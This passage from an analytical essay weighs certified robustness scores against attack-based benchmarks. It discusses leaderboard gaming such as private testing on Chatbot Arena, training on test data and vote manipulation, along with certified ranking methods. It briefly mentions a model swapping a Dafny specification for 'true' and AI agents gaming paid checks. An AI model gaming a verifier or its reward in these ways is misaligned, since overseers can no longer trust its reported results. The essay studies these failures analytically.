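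Adversarial Goodhart occurs when people game a measure to serve their own goals. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Most gaming by sellers is of this kind. A sound proof keeps sellers from reporting a false result about the stated property, but they can still choose a convenient distance, limit or set of pictures, or look for a bug in the verifier.

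### How companies treat a public score

Vendors have hardly begun to compete on certified scores, so the best evidence of what they might do comes from rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Each model's score depends on its wins and losses and on the strength of its opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To see how much this helps, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the best of 27 identical models could be expected to score about 21 points above its true value. Most of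 the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes in the ranking, as they disclose.

A deterministic verifier would give identical models the same certified accuracy on the same pictures, as long as no verification run timed out, so neither model could falsely appear to be ahead. A vendor could still train 27 different networks and publish the one that happens to do best on the public test pictures.

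Singh and colleagues also trained three versions of one model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data taken from Chatbot Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of Arena prompts where another AI model acts as the judge. The win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, was 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the improvement didn't carry over to that test. Companies with access to past Arena prompts have a further advantage, because prompts recur. In January, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word.

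Training on the test questions themselves is a cruder method. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many parts of a benchmark a developer would have to train on to reach first place. The answer for the median model depends heavily on how the ranking combines the results:

| Method of combining results | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
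|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 28% | 54% |
| Median score | 40% | 50% |
| Majority of head-to-head comparisons | 51% | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% |

A mean is easy to rig because large gains in a few subjects can offset lower scores in the rest. If a model averages 60% over 57 subjects and the leader averages 70%, the model is 570 points behind in total. Raising nine subjects from 30% to 100% gains 630 points. The mean win rate counts only how many rivals the model beats in each subject, so a developer has to cheat in many more subjects. Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a subject produces a perfect score there and does no harm elsewhere, which makes cheating look easier than it is. A drawback of the mean win rate is that a model's score can change when other models enter or leave the ranking.

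Certified scores have no special protection against gaming. Their rankings keep a separate list for each test set, so training on a single set of images would be enough to move up a list.

Rankings based on votes can also be easy to change. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, examined 57,477 Arena votes and found that reversing three or deleting five was enough to change the top model, because the top two were very close. They had to choose these votes carefully, since random changes had almost no effect, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone rigged the ranking. When they required a change in rank to exceed the margins of error, it took 13 times as many altered votes on average. The top model was harder to change on MT-Bench, where experts compare the answers, and doing so took 46 reversals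 among 3,355 comparisons. Certified accuracy involves no votes, but small leads can be easily overturned there too, such as the lead of 13 pictures in CTBench.

### The case against proofs

Certified scores could still do more harm than benchmarks, because buyers know that a benchmark result is provisional, while a "guarantee" sounds final. Cullen and colleagues fear complacency, and they also want only trusted people to have access to certificates. Their concern, which is specific to certificates, is that an attacker who can see an input's certified radius knows which changes are bound to fail and can concentrate on the rest. This applies to the radii of individual inputs, so a vendor could still publish its overall certified accuracy.

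Proofs may also draw attention to the kinds of robustness that researchers can prove. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and a vendor that wins contracts with it has little reason to work on robustness to stickers or bad weather.

Certified benchmarks are also slower to revise. If someone invents a new attack, an attack-based benchmark can include it as soon as the code works. Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to attack the models on their list, and say they will replace their standard attacks if a better set appears. A certified benchmark can easily raise its perturbation limit from 2/255 to 3/255, but covering a new kind of change takes new mathematics and a new verifier. For example, testers can already try rewording prompts, but no one has yet found a satisfactory way to define which rewordings a certificate should cover.

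The best argument for verified scores is that every test has a narrow scope, and a written specification makes it visible. Nobody wrote down what a Chatbot Arena score covers. It depends on what users happen to ask, and Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. To find out how companies were using private tests, they had to collect and analyse data on 2 million votes and 243 models. Anyone who opens a Dafny file can see whether a model has replaced the specification with "true". A buyer who reads "each pixel may change by at most 2/255" can object that real attackers use stickers, which change pixels by more than that.

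This reply is persuasive for regulators and large buyers, who have staff to read specifications, but weaker for everyone else. The limits of the Windows 2000 security certificate were also public, and buyers could still ignore them. A benchmark can have a written threat model too, as RobustBench does, so the visibility of a score's limits depends more on careful specification than on proof.

### Combining scores

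A buyer can use both certified and adversarial accuracy, since the true figure lies between them. Reporting both makes it harder for a seller to gain from improving only one. A seller who moves from model A to model B in the earlier example would have to publish a lower adversarial accuracy, if the attacks are good.

That condition suggests dividing the work. The seller can run the verification, because carelessness there only lowers its own score, as long as someone else checks that the verifier is sound. The buyer, or an outside team whose pay doesn't depend on the result, should run the attacks.

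Adding more checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on paying AI agents for results, proves this for a simple case. If each of K independent checks catches a false claim with probability s, and a false claim that gets caught never pays, then the share of gaming is at most

(1 − s)^K

Three independent checks that each catch 60% of false claims would together miss 6.4% of them. A single perfect check would miss none, and a sound verifier comes close to that for claims about the stated property. But certified accuracy, adversarial accuracy and accuracy on hidden test images aren't independent checks if they all limit pixel changes to 2/255, because all three will miss failures caused by a sticker on a sign. Testing on photographs of signs in the rain would add more than a fourth test at 2/255.

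Hidden test pictures work well with proofs, because the property being proved can be public even if the pictures are secret. Sellers can't train on pictures they haven't seen, but buyers have to trust whoever keeps them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of this arrangement, both in rankings based on public votes and in those where a company chooses the questions. Outsiders can't see whether the hidden pictures suit the task, and their keeper may do other business with the sellers. Hidden tests can also leak easily. A company that runs its own model for Chatbot Arena receives every prompt sent to that model, so a hidden test works better if the evaluator runs the model on its own computers.

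Rankings can also be certified. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) attaches a number to each claim that one model beats another. With a chosen confidence, such as 95%, the claim is right unless someone has corrupted more than that number of votes. The number resembles a certified radius, except that it bounds corrupted votes instead of changes to pixels.

The method works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and stakes a tenth of the money on model A at even odds before every vote. Each win multiplies the money by 1.1, and each loss multiplies it by 0.9. If A is really no better than B and all votes are genuine, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. Suppose A wins 600 votes out of 1,000, with no ties:

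```
money = 1.1^600 × 0.9^400 = about $3.4 million
```

A forged vote can multiply the money by at most 1.1. One can divide $3.4 million by 1.1 a total of 126 times before it drops below $20, so the claim withstands 126 forged votes. No method could do much better than 200, because if 200 of A's wins were forged, the genuine votes would be tied at 400 each. An attacker who can reverse genuine votes does more damage, since each reversal turns a factor of 0.9 into 1.1, and the same claim withstands only 60 of those. (The full method combines 14 different bet sizes.)

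The calculation can also account for private testing. If a company picks the best of 27 versions, the gambler has to reach $540 instead of $20, which lowers the tolerance by about 35 forged votes. The organizer has to know the number of versions, so companies would need to register them.

On 1.8 million real Arena votes, Khosravi and Huo found that claims about clearly separated models withstand up to about 2,000 forged votes. When they made claims about all pairs of models at once, they couldn't certify whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better. They also couldn't certify the order of the top two models on any of five benchmarks for leading models, and no claim about the top five withstood more than seven contaminated questions. If rankings included these numbers, vendors could advertise far fewer wins. The guarantee covers only the measurement gap, though, since genuine votes can still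 favor the wrong qualities.

*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) tries to certify the link between a score and harm in audits of platforms, which can change the form of harmful content so that it scores lower but does just as much harm. In one example, every listed class of harmful content scores at least 0.85, whichever variant the platform uses. If the platform's average score is 0.20, its share of harmful content can't exceed 0.20/0.85, or 23.5%. If some variant scored only 0.05, the limit would be 400%, which is useless. The auditor still has to list the harmful classes and their variants, so the guarantee doesn't cover harm that nobody thought of.

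### What would settle the question

No study appears to have compared certified and attack-based scores under commercial pressure. The historical record can't show which kind resists gaming better, because far more researchers have tried to break attack-based defences than have looked for bugs in verifiers, and nobody has yet had much money at stake on a certified score. The way ACR came to favour easy inputs shows only that researchers can drift towards exploiting a certified metric's weaknesses even when they have no sales to gain.

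An experiment could provide better evidence. Developers would build models for the same task with the same budget, and the organizers would pay one group for certified accuracy, one for accuracy under a known set of attacks, and one for both. A separate team would then test all the models on what a buyer needs, using new images, realistic changes, and attacks the developers hadn't seen. Neither the developers nor the people who set the rewards should know these tests in advance.

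The organizers would have to compare what share of each score's gain carries over to the buyer's measure and how many points the buyer's measure rises. Suppose paying for certified accuracy raises that score by 10 points and the buyer's measure by 8, while paying for adversarial accuracy raises that score by 30 points and the buyer's measure by 15. The certified score resisted gaming better, since 80% of its gain was real, compared with 50% for the benchmark, but the buyer gained more from the benchmark. The case for certified scores would be strong if they did better on both results and continued to do so when developers had more time to find loopholes.

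AI agents could play the developers, making it affordable to repeat the contest hundreds of times with different tasks and rewards. Companies may behave differently from agents because they have reputations to protect and can lobby for a convenient threat model. So if a large buyer introduces a minimum certified score, researchers should test vendors' models from before and after the change on the same hidden tasks, and compare the results with those of vendors that didn't bid for the contract.
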